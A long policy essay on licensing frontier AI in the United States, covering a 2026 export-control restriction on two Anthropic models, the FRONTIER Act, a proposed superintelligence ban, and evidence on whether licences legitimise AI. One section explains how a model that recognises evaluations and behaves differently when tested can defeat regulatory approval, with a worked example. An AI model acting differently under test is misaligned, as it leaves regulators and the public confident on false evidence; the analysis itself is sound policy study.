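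Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used its existing powers over exports to restrict two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable the models for all its customers to comply.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted this outcome and knew the directive would produce it. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that might have given unapproved users access to Fable's hacking abilities. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences,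 perhaps within a few weeks.

Anthropic proposed tests like those for aircraft, after which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares this proposal with one that OpenAI had published eight days earlier, under which the evaluator could not block a release.

The June directive gave the government roughly the power Anthropic had proposed, but without the tests. Transformer agrees that dangerous models probably need official oversight, but calls this "the worst version" of a licensing regime. Officials had not agreed in advance what would make a model too dangerous, and they acted after customers had started using the model. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, so outsiders could not easily tell whether safety was the real reason for the directive.

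### Why observers called it licensing

OpenAI's next release showed how the directive might influence other companies. On 26 June the company previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked for the limited launch. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with officials to make the model generally available as soon as possible. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

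In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration's steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step had created one. A company that had just seen what happened to Anthropic would find it hard to refuse an official request, even if the law allowed it to.

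The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, strongly opposes the administration but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to the secrecy. It warns that if nobody outside the government knows the rules, officials could give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. It does not claim that either has happened.

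The qualification "de facto" matters because no statute generally prohibits releasing a frontier model, so the government had no permit to grant in Biber and Ruhl's sense. There is also no published application procedure or set of conditions, which are two of Scott's four parts of a licensing scheme. But the government clearly had a credible way to punish a company that released a model against its wishes.

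None of this required permission to train models. Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained the models in question, and neither the order nor the directive forbade them to train new ones. The directive did somewhat limit internal use, because it cut off access for Anthropic's foreign employees.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has considered giving such powers a basis in law. On 23 July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among its sponsors. The bill defines a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts heavier duties on developers with more money.

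| Developer | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an independent auditor; file a yearly statement |
| Very large frontier | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a government-licensed verifier to assess whether the safety measures are adequate |

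A large frontier developer would need a current statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The statement contains little more than the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the government could not refuse permission on the grounds that a training plan was dangerous. The requirement is therefore registration in Koumenta's terms, though it resembles a training licence. The developer would also pay a fee, and a company that failed to file would face a penalty of $10,000 a day.

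The bill would license the verifiers. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were adequate. It would report on each developer at least every six months and recommend corrections. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to act. This would give verifiers a reason to report problems, although developers would choose which verifier to hire.

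Under the standard they apply, safety measures are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident, for instance if the model helped someone make a biological weapon. A more useful model could therefore lawfully carry more risk than a less useful one.

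The bill would let the government directly stop training, but only in an emergency. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or release for up to 45 days after making a preliminary finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A 90-day final order could follow, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times with a new finding each time. Wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

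These orders would have protections that the June directive lacked. The developer could ask for a hearing, and a federal court could overturn a final order. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions where necessary, and explain them to Congress. Such an order would be the only lawful way for the government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, though officials might still try to act on some other ground.

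Fathom (2026), a non-profit organisation that developed and promotes the idea of independent verifiers, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to intervene earlier. Under the current draft, the government would have few ways to make a company fix a weakness before a catastrophe was imminent. The bill's threshold may create a similar delay. Officials would have to review it at least every two years, but they could only raise it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to change the law to lower the threshold.

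The bill would also stop states from imposing their own new duties on AI developers in areas such as safety reporting and audits. In September it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the bill might become part of a larger package ready for a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

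### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a far more restrictive bill on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI below that level until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules. After that, companies building advanced AI would need a federal charter, and each advanced model would need approval before release, according to Scripps News.

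The bill therefore combines a ban, a moratorium and a licence. A charter would cover the company, while the approval would cover a particular model. Companies would have to give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities. Those that broke the rules could lose their charters and have to surrender their technology for destruction, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders said he had based the penalties on those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

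The ban's scope depends on its definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the planned bill, includes systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Their statement introducing the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. The earlier wording sets a lower bar and could plausibly cover models already in use. Both versions also include any system able to disempower humanity, however it performs on other tasks.

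The bill would also ban what Casar calls "AI building AI". This could restrict work that companies are already doing, since the sponsors say in their statement that models can automate research to build smarter AI. But Casar told reporters that nobody was coming to take away their ChatGPT.

The length of the pause would depend on politics as well as safety. If Congress or the president was slow to set up the department, advanced development would stay paused even if researchers had solved the problems that worried the sponsors. A government that wanted to end the pause quickly could rush out weak rules. The Associated Press reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Congress controlled by Republicans (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in January if Congress has not passed it.

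### The designs compared

| Design | Forbidden by default | What permission allows | Who decides | When permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* (proposal) | Training above a computation threshold, and releasing the resulting model | Training one model, then releasing it on set terms | A regulator | The next covered model needs a new authorisation |
| ControlAI (proposal) | Training above 10²⁵ operations; running very large computing facilities; building applications on licensed models | The activity each licence covers, but never superintelligence | An independent national regulator | When the regulator revokes it; no fixed term |
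| US practice since June 2026 | Nothing by general law | In practice, a limited or broad release after government review | The administration, under unpublished rules | No set date; officials used export controls to withdraw two released models |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Work on frontier models by large developers that have not filed a statement | Training, internal use and release, unless an emergency order stops them | The Commerce Secretary, for emergency orders | The statement needs yearly renewal; an order can suspend work for up to 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days |
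| Sanders and Casar (bill) | Superintelligence, permanently; other advanced development, until rules exist | Development by chartered companies, and release of approved models | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | A company can lose its charter for breaking the rules |

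## Whether licensing AI training would legitimise it

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer could lawfully train a frontier model as long as it had filed a basic yearly statement about itself. Someone who thinks nobody should build such models could reasonably consider this worse than having no law. Today a company has to defend its decision to build. Under the Act, it could reply that it had met the legal requirements, and the argument would shift to whether it had completed its paperwork correctly. If the model later did serious harm, the company could say that it had acted with official permission.

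A stricter licence might legitimise AI training even more, because officials would have examined the risks and accepted them. Critics would then have to dispute the judgement of experts who had seen confidential evidence, which is harder than disputing a company's assurances. Britain's 1990 decision to license embryo research similarly narrowed later debate at the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority to the 14-day limit on keeping embryos.

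### Who makes the objection

Few people have published the objection that licensing would legitimise AI training. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, comes closest in The Verge's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*. Many speakers at the hearing had proposed licences. West feared a "superficial checkbox exercise" in which companies would say "yep, we're licensed" and carry on as before, without facing real liability when their systems went wrong.

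Some industry leaders wanted licensing, which made critics more suspicious. Sam Altman of OpenAI urged Congress to create an agency to license the development of AI systems above a certain level of ability, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. West's concern about liability has a precedent, since FDA approval protects makers of the riskiest medical devices from many injury claims. Congress could address this concern by stating in the law that a licence is no defence in court.

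Several campaigners for a pause or a ban have asked for licensing, though they might seem the most likely people to object to it. PauseAI (2024) wants an international agency to approve large training runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers human extinction the likely result of building smarter-than-human AI too soon, and its head, Malo Bourgon, asked senators for an office "with the power to license" frontier development (Bourgon, 2023, *Written statement*). ControlAI has designed its own licensing scheme.

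In *Superintelligence*, a debate on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with the former White House AI adviser Dean Ball, the physicist Max Tegmark defended a ban on superintelligence. Ball said Tegmark was really describing a licensing regime. Tegmark agreed, saying it was "very much inspired by how we do it for other tech".

These campaigners probably worry less about legitimising AI because they want licences that would be very hard to get. PauseAI would allow developers to train models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only if they could guarantee safety. It accepts that this may never be possible, in which case the agency would never approve such a model. West, by contrast, was thinking of a licence that companies could easily get.

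### Three replies

AI has become normal without a training licence, so a licence could hardly make it much more normal. More than a billion people use AI, and about a quarter of American adults use chatbots every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

People can use AI without approving of it. Gallup found in 2026 that familiarity with AI had risen in every age group and that negative views had risen too. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, 47 percent said AI did more harm than good, up from 27 percent in 2024. Disapproval is therefore still common enough that a licence could reduce it. People can also accept today's chatbots and oppose more powerful systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose an international agreement that would halt dangerous advances but keep current, safe applications available.

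Supporters of licensing also argue that it gives officials the power to refuse permission. According to an October 2026 article on the news site Common Dreams, insurance and compensation work only when someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which nobody could do after a catastrophe. A government therefore needs the legal authority to stop dangerous work beforehand. The American government had no such authority over AI in June 2026, when it applied export controls to two models that customers were already using.

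The strength of this reply depends on how willing the regulator is to refuse applications. By 2008 the HFEA had refused one application for a research licence, and France approved every reactor it considered. A rarely used power to refuse can still deter the worst applications, but it may do little to stop a whole line of research.

The third reply is that a ban needs an authority to enforce it, and licensing would help to build one. PauseAI would enforce its limits by tracking chips, inspecting data centres and rewarding whistleblowers. ControlAI's licence for data centres would give officials some of the same information, so they could enforce a ban much sooner than if they started from nothing. In Volokh's example, gun registration leads to confiscation in the same way. So a licence could start a slippery slope towards prohibition as well as towards wider permission.

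Some supporters of a ban think it would need less bureaucracy. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a ban enacted now need not be particularly invasive, because training a leading model takes so many specialised chips and so much electricity. Someone would still have to find the chips and check how their owners used them.

### Critics with other grounds

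Computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, doubt that a government could enforce licensing for long. They point out that the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. They also cite Falcon, an openly available language model trained on 384 chips over 60 days. That would cost about $800,000 at the lowest price they quote, $1.44 per chip per hour. They conclude that licensing would delay the problem by a few years at most, after which too many people could afford to build dangerous models.

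They were writing when GPT-4 was among the most capable models. Training the leading models has since become more expensive, which makes those models easier to license but does not address the argument about models that have fallen behind. A licence can delay the spread of a dangerous ability without stopping it, and the delay is useful only if people use the time to prepare defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan also expect licensing to concentrate the industry in a few companies, so that thousands of applications would depend on the same models and share their security flaws. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) similarly warns that the proposals of Anderljung and colleagues would entrench a small number of companies. The evidence from medical devices supports this concern, because many more new firms entered the market after the FDA relaxed its requirements.

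Kapoor and Narayanan make a point close to the legitimation objection. They think licensed companies would gain power in policy debates and could dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders. A licence might thus make its holders more respectable even if it didn't improve the technology's reputation.

Ball's main concern is political power. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he calls licensing "too deep a concentration of power over too fundamental and diffuse a technology". He expects AI companies and groups opposed to AI to put pressure on the licensor. In his debate with Tegmark, he predicted that people whose jobs or businesses were threatened would use the licence to block useful changes. He would prefer private organisations to check companies' safety claims, an idea that also appears in the FRONTIER Act.

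Ball therefore fears that licensing will hold AI back, while West fears that it will approve AI too easily. The history of American nuclear power suggests that both could be right at different times. Licensing first kept decisions among people friendly to the industry, but later let opponents use hearings and lawsuits, which helped to stop new plants.

### Whether labels make people trust AI

A licence might lead people to think AI is safer than it is. The closest evidence comes from experiments with certification labels. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland about uses of AI such as medical diagnosis and hiring. Participants rated how much they would trust an AI system and how willing they would be to use it, before and after learning that it had a label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 out of 100, and willingness to use the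 system rose from 53 to 61. The study had no comparison group, so some of the rise may have come from participants guessing what the researchers expected.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by randomly deciding who saw a label. Their largest experiment had 846 participants, chosen to represent the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. They read about a fictional system that either assessed job applications or recommended music. Some read that experts had checked it and awarded it a label for trustworthy AI, while others read that it had no label. On a seven-point scale, the label raised trust by roughly 0.8 to 1 point and the intention to use the system by about half a point. The effects were about as large for job applications as for music.

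In two smaller experiments with people recruited largely through social media, the label raised the intention to use the system by between 1.1 and 2.5 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The main comparison may also exaggerate the effect, because everyone in the largest experiment read that some AI systems had a label, and people who learned that this system had none may have judged it more harshly as a result.

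de Almeida and colleagues also found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less. If licences have the same effect, small developers could suffer even if the law did not require them to have one. Their models might look inferior simply because they were too small to need a licence.

Other research is less clear. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which labels increased trust in AI and another that found no evidence that they did. One suggested explanation is that labels matter most for systems people already find moderately trustworthy. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes an earlier study that found no effect from labels, perhaps because participants did not know what the labels meant. It also reports that about 71 percent of investors who had used automated advisers called professional certification very important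 in choosing a financial adviser. Such self-reports are weaker evidence than an experiment, because people often misjudge what will influence them.

Stated trust may also change more than behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI system that agreed too readily with its users. Among 2,610 people, warnings about this tendency slightly lowered trust in the system's competence and morals, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. A label saying only that the system was AI had no detectable effect on trust.

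None of these labels was a training licence, which would mean only that officials had accepted a developer's plan. The labels in de Almeida and colleagues' experiments told people that experts considered a finished system trustworthy. Officials can accept a risk without thinking the system is trustworthy, but people may miss the distinction, as many did with authorised e-cigarettes, and developers would have a strong incentive to advertise the licence. The British experiment on crypto is probably the best guide, because it tested the effect of regulation itself. Investment rose modestly, and some participants held false beliefs about protection.

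### People who cannot decline the risk

The label studies are about people deciding whether to use a product, but the people at risk from training are mostly bystanders. Someone who has never used a chatbot could still die from a biological weapon made with a model's help. Common Dreams argues that the public "bears the catastrophic risk without ever having been asked".

Greater use of AI would not show that a licence had benefited bystanders. If a licence led more people to use AI, the extra revenue could pay for more training and increase the risk to everyone else. Even some users have little choice. A job applicant may not want an AI system to assess her, but the employer decides whether to use one.

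A licence could still make bystanders less inclined, as voters, to demand stricter rules, though experience with nuclear power and fracking suggests that it might not. Official permission did little to win over people living with the risk, and it may have added to their resentment. Most people do not live near where AI models are trained, however, so they may feel less imposed upon. Data centres are an exception, and they featured prominently in major races before the 2026 midterm elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

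### Tests that a model may recognise

The approval approach also depends on unbiased tests. Regulators would grant a training licence before there is a finished model to test, and later tests can mislead if a model detects them and behaves differently from usual. Developers have reported signs that some of their models can detect when they are being evaluated.

A small change to the earlier numerical example shows how this could undermine approval. In that example, the regulator approved a product after one successful test because its expected quality was 0.4, just above the standard of 0.39. Suppose the worse type of product can recognise a test and succeeds in tests as often as the better type. The regulator then can't learn from a success which type the product is, or how the worse type performs in ordinary use. The expected quality is now about 0.35, halfway between 0.444 for the better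 type and 0.25 for the worse, and below the standard. A regulator unaware that the worse type can recognise tests would still calculate 0.4 and approve the product.

People who trusted this approval would be more confident than the evidence justified, even though the regulator had followed its procedure honestly. This is the strongest reason to think a licence could mislead the public about AI more than drug approval does about drugs. The size of the difference would depend on how well testers could disguise their tests or check a model's behaviour in normal use.

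Tegmark and Ball disagreed about whether a licensor could get good enough evidence. Tegmark wanted companies to demonstrate safety with numbers. He said nuclear companies must do this by showing that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. Ball replied that aviation regulators approve specific claims about parts of an aircraft, such as the chemistry of a turbine, and that it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a general-purpose AI system. If Ball is right, a licence issued soon would rest on weak evidence. Tegmark would want the licence refused until the evidence improved.

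### Norms among the public and researchers

A licensing law might also lead people to think that most others accept advanced AI. Most Americans are now wary of it. In September 2026, the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC polled 2,140 adults, of whom 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In February, 63 percent had said it was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

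Neither figure measures how people would react to a licence, but the AP-NORC poll gives some reason to expect a weak effect. Only 31 percent of adults approved of President Trump's handling of AI, and 39 percent said neither party could be trusted to do a good job. A licence may do little to reassure people who distrust the government on AI, just as full approval of the Pfizer vaccine did not persuade some unvaccinated Americans.

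In the same poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Some of them might take a licensing law as proof that someone was in charge, and stop pressing for anything stricter. This would be reasonable if the licensor could control development, but a mistake if it only collected statements. To find out whether licensing reassures people in this way, researchers could survey the same people before and after a licensing law passed, asking separately about AI, its regulation and what they thought other people believed.

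A licence would probably change norms among AI researchers less than the germline editing criteria did among biologists. Many AI researchers already build frontier models at well-known companies, so they do not need official permission to make the work respectable. A licence might matter more to people who have stayed away because they think the work is reckless. It could also make unlicensed training look worse, if specialists react to lawbreaking as participants in Lane and colleagues' experiments did.

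Company rules may already be changing what researchers consider responsible. Several developers have adopted responsible scaling policies, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues that these voluntary policies help to "legitimize the idea that serious precautions can be necessary" and so make binding rules easier to introduce. *Responsible Scaling Policies are risk management done wrong* argues that the framework will do harm by default and that companies should start from established risk management methods. Neither essay has data on researchers' attitudes. Still, official rules can make caution respectable as well as the activity they govern.

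### Investment and wider permission

Independent power producers grew quickly after the Supreme Court gave them legal security, but frontier AI has attracted enormous investment without a licence. Common Dreams reported that Anthropic had committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable. An AI licence would therefore probably attract little extra investment unless investors seriously feared a ban, in which case a licence that removed the threat could be very valuable.

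Licence holders might also defend their position, as the independent power producers did, but AI already has powerful interest groups. Common Dreams warns that once pension funds own shares in AI companies, a vast group of investors will oppose any attempt to slow development. It proposes requiring a federal licence before a frontier developer can sell shares to the public. This favours acting early, because a licensor would find it easier to refuse permission before millions of people had savings in these companies.

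Boundary widening seems more likely to carry over from embryo research to AI training. Few people had reason to challenge the 14-day limit for decades because scientists could not reach it, but frontier developers would reach a limit on computation almost immediately. If a regulator licensed one model at a time, companies could present each new model as a small step from the last. Volokh's account suggests that small steps attract less opposition than a large one.

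A fixed limit on computation can also become looser as training methods improve. If developers can build the same model with half the computation, they can build a more capable one within the same limit. PauseAI has therefore suggested limiting the publication of more efficient training methods, which would extend control from companies to scientific ideas. That would be a much more serious restriction than a licence for a few very large training runs.

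### How licence designs compare

Some of these risks depend on the design of the licence. Nobody has tested the designs on frontier AI, so the expected effects below are inferences from other technologies.

| Design | Likely effect for AI | Case that supports it | Strength of the support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition as the default | Makes unlicensed training look worse and puts the burden of proof on developers | British embryo research; experiments on legal limits | Good for the stigma of breaking the law, weaker for slowing development |
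| Licences that expire | Forces a new decision and may make permission seem less permanent | British research licences, each for one project and a limited time | Weak, since no study compares them with permanent licences |
| Fixed ceilings | Slows boundary widening | The 14-day limit and the ban on choosing a baby's sex for social reasons | Moderate, since both have lasted for decades but only one faced early pressure |
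| Published refusals | Lets outsiders judge whether the licensor ever says no, but may make a licence more impressive | The HFEA's low refusal rate; authorised e-cigarettes | Weak, and the effects point in different directions |
| A licensor with no duty to promote the industry | Avoids a common reason for distrust | The American and Japanese nuclear regulators | Good for the harm of combining the roles, weak for the benefit of separating them later |

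A prohibition can include conditions for lifting it, and those conditions can become goals to work towards. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, organised a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until both most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it. In the organisers' poll, which thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 64 percent agreed and 5 percent supported the status quo.

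The proposed conditions for lifting a prohibition on superintelligence closely resemble those that scientists set for germline editing in 2015. Within 14 months, an American committee had weakened the requirement for public agreement on germline editing. If a prohibition on superintelligence is to last, the law should specify who decides whether the public has agreed, and how.

Expiry dates would help only if the licensor could realistically refuse a renewal. After several years, a company might have signed long contracts for computing power, and its customers might depend on its models. Common Dreams proposes that the power to pause training should override "take-or-pay" contracts, which require a company to pay for computing power even if it goes unused. Without that override, officials might renew a licence mainly because stopping had become too expensive.

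MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a much lower ceiling than the thresholds in most licensing plans. It suggests monitoring training runs above 10²² operations and capping them at 10²⁴. The model in the earlier example needed 3 × 10²⁵ operations, thirty times that limit. ControlAI would let a developer apply for a licence to train the same model.

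*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* says that numerical ceilings are easy to state and have worked in nuclear treaties. But it warns that company lawyers would find ways around a limit on computation, and that fines might become just another business cost. It favours forbidding particular abilities, such as self-replication. This would target the danger more directly, but regulators would again have to rely on tests, and a model might recognise some of them as tests.

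Publishing refusals could show whether a licence was hard to get, but the number of refusals alone would be misleading. A company might withdraw its application after officials privately warned it of problems, as may have happened with British embryo research. The licensor should therefore also publish withdrawals and the changes it demanded, leaving out details that would help someone build a dangerous system. This could make the licences it grants look more like marks of quality. The FDA's many refusals may have had that effect for e-cigarettes.

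The licensor's funding matters as well as its legal duties. ControlAI suggests that its proposed independent regulator fund itself with fees from the companies it regulates, as the FDA does. This would give the regulator, like the HFEA, a financial stake in the activity it oversees. The problem could be worse in frontier AI because there are only a handful of developers, so a regulator that stopped one of them from training might lose a large part of its budget. Congress could avoid this by funding the regulator from general taxation.
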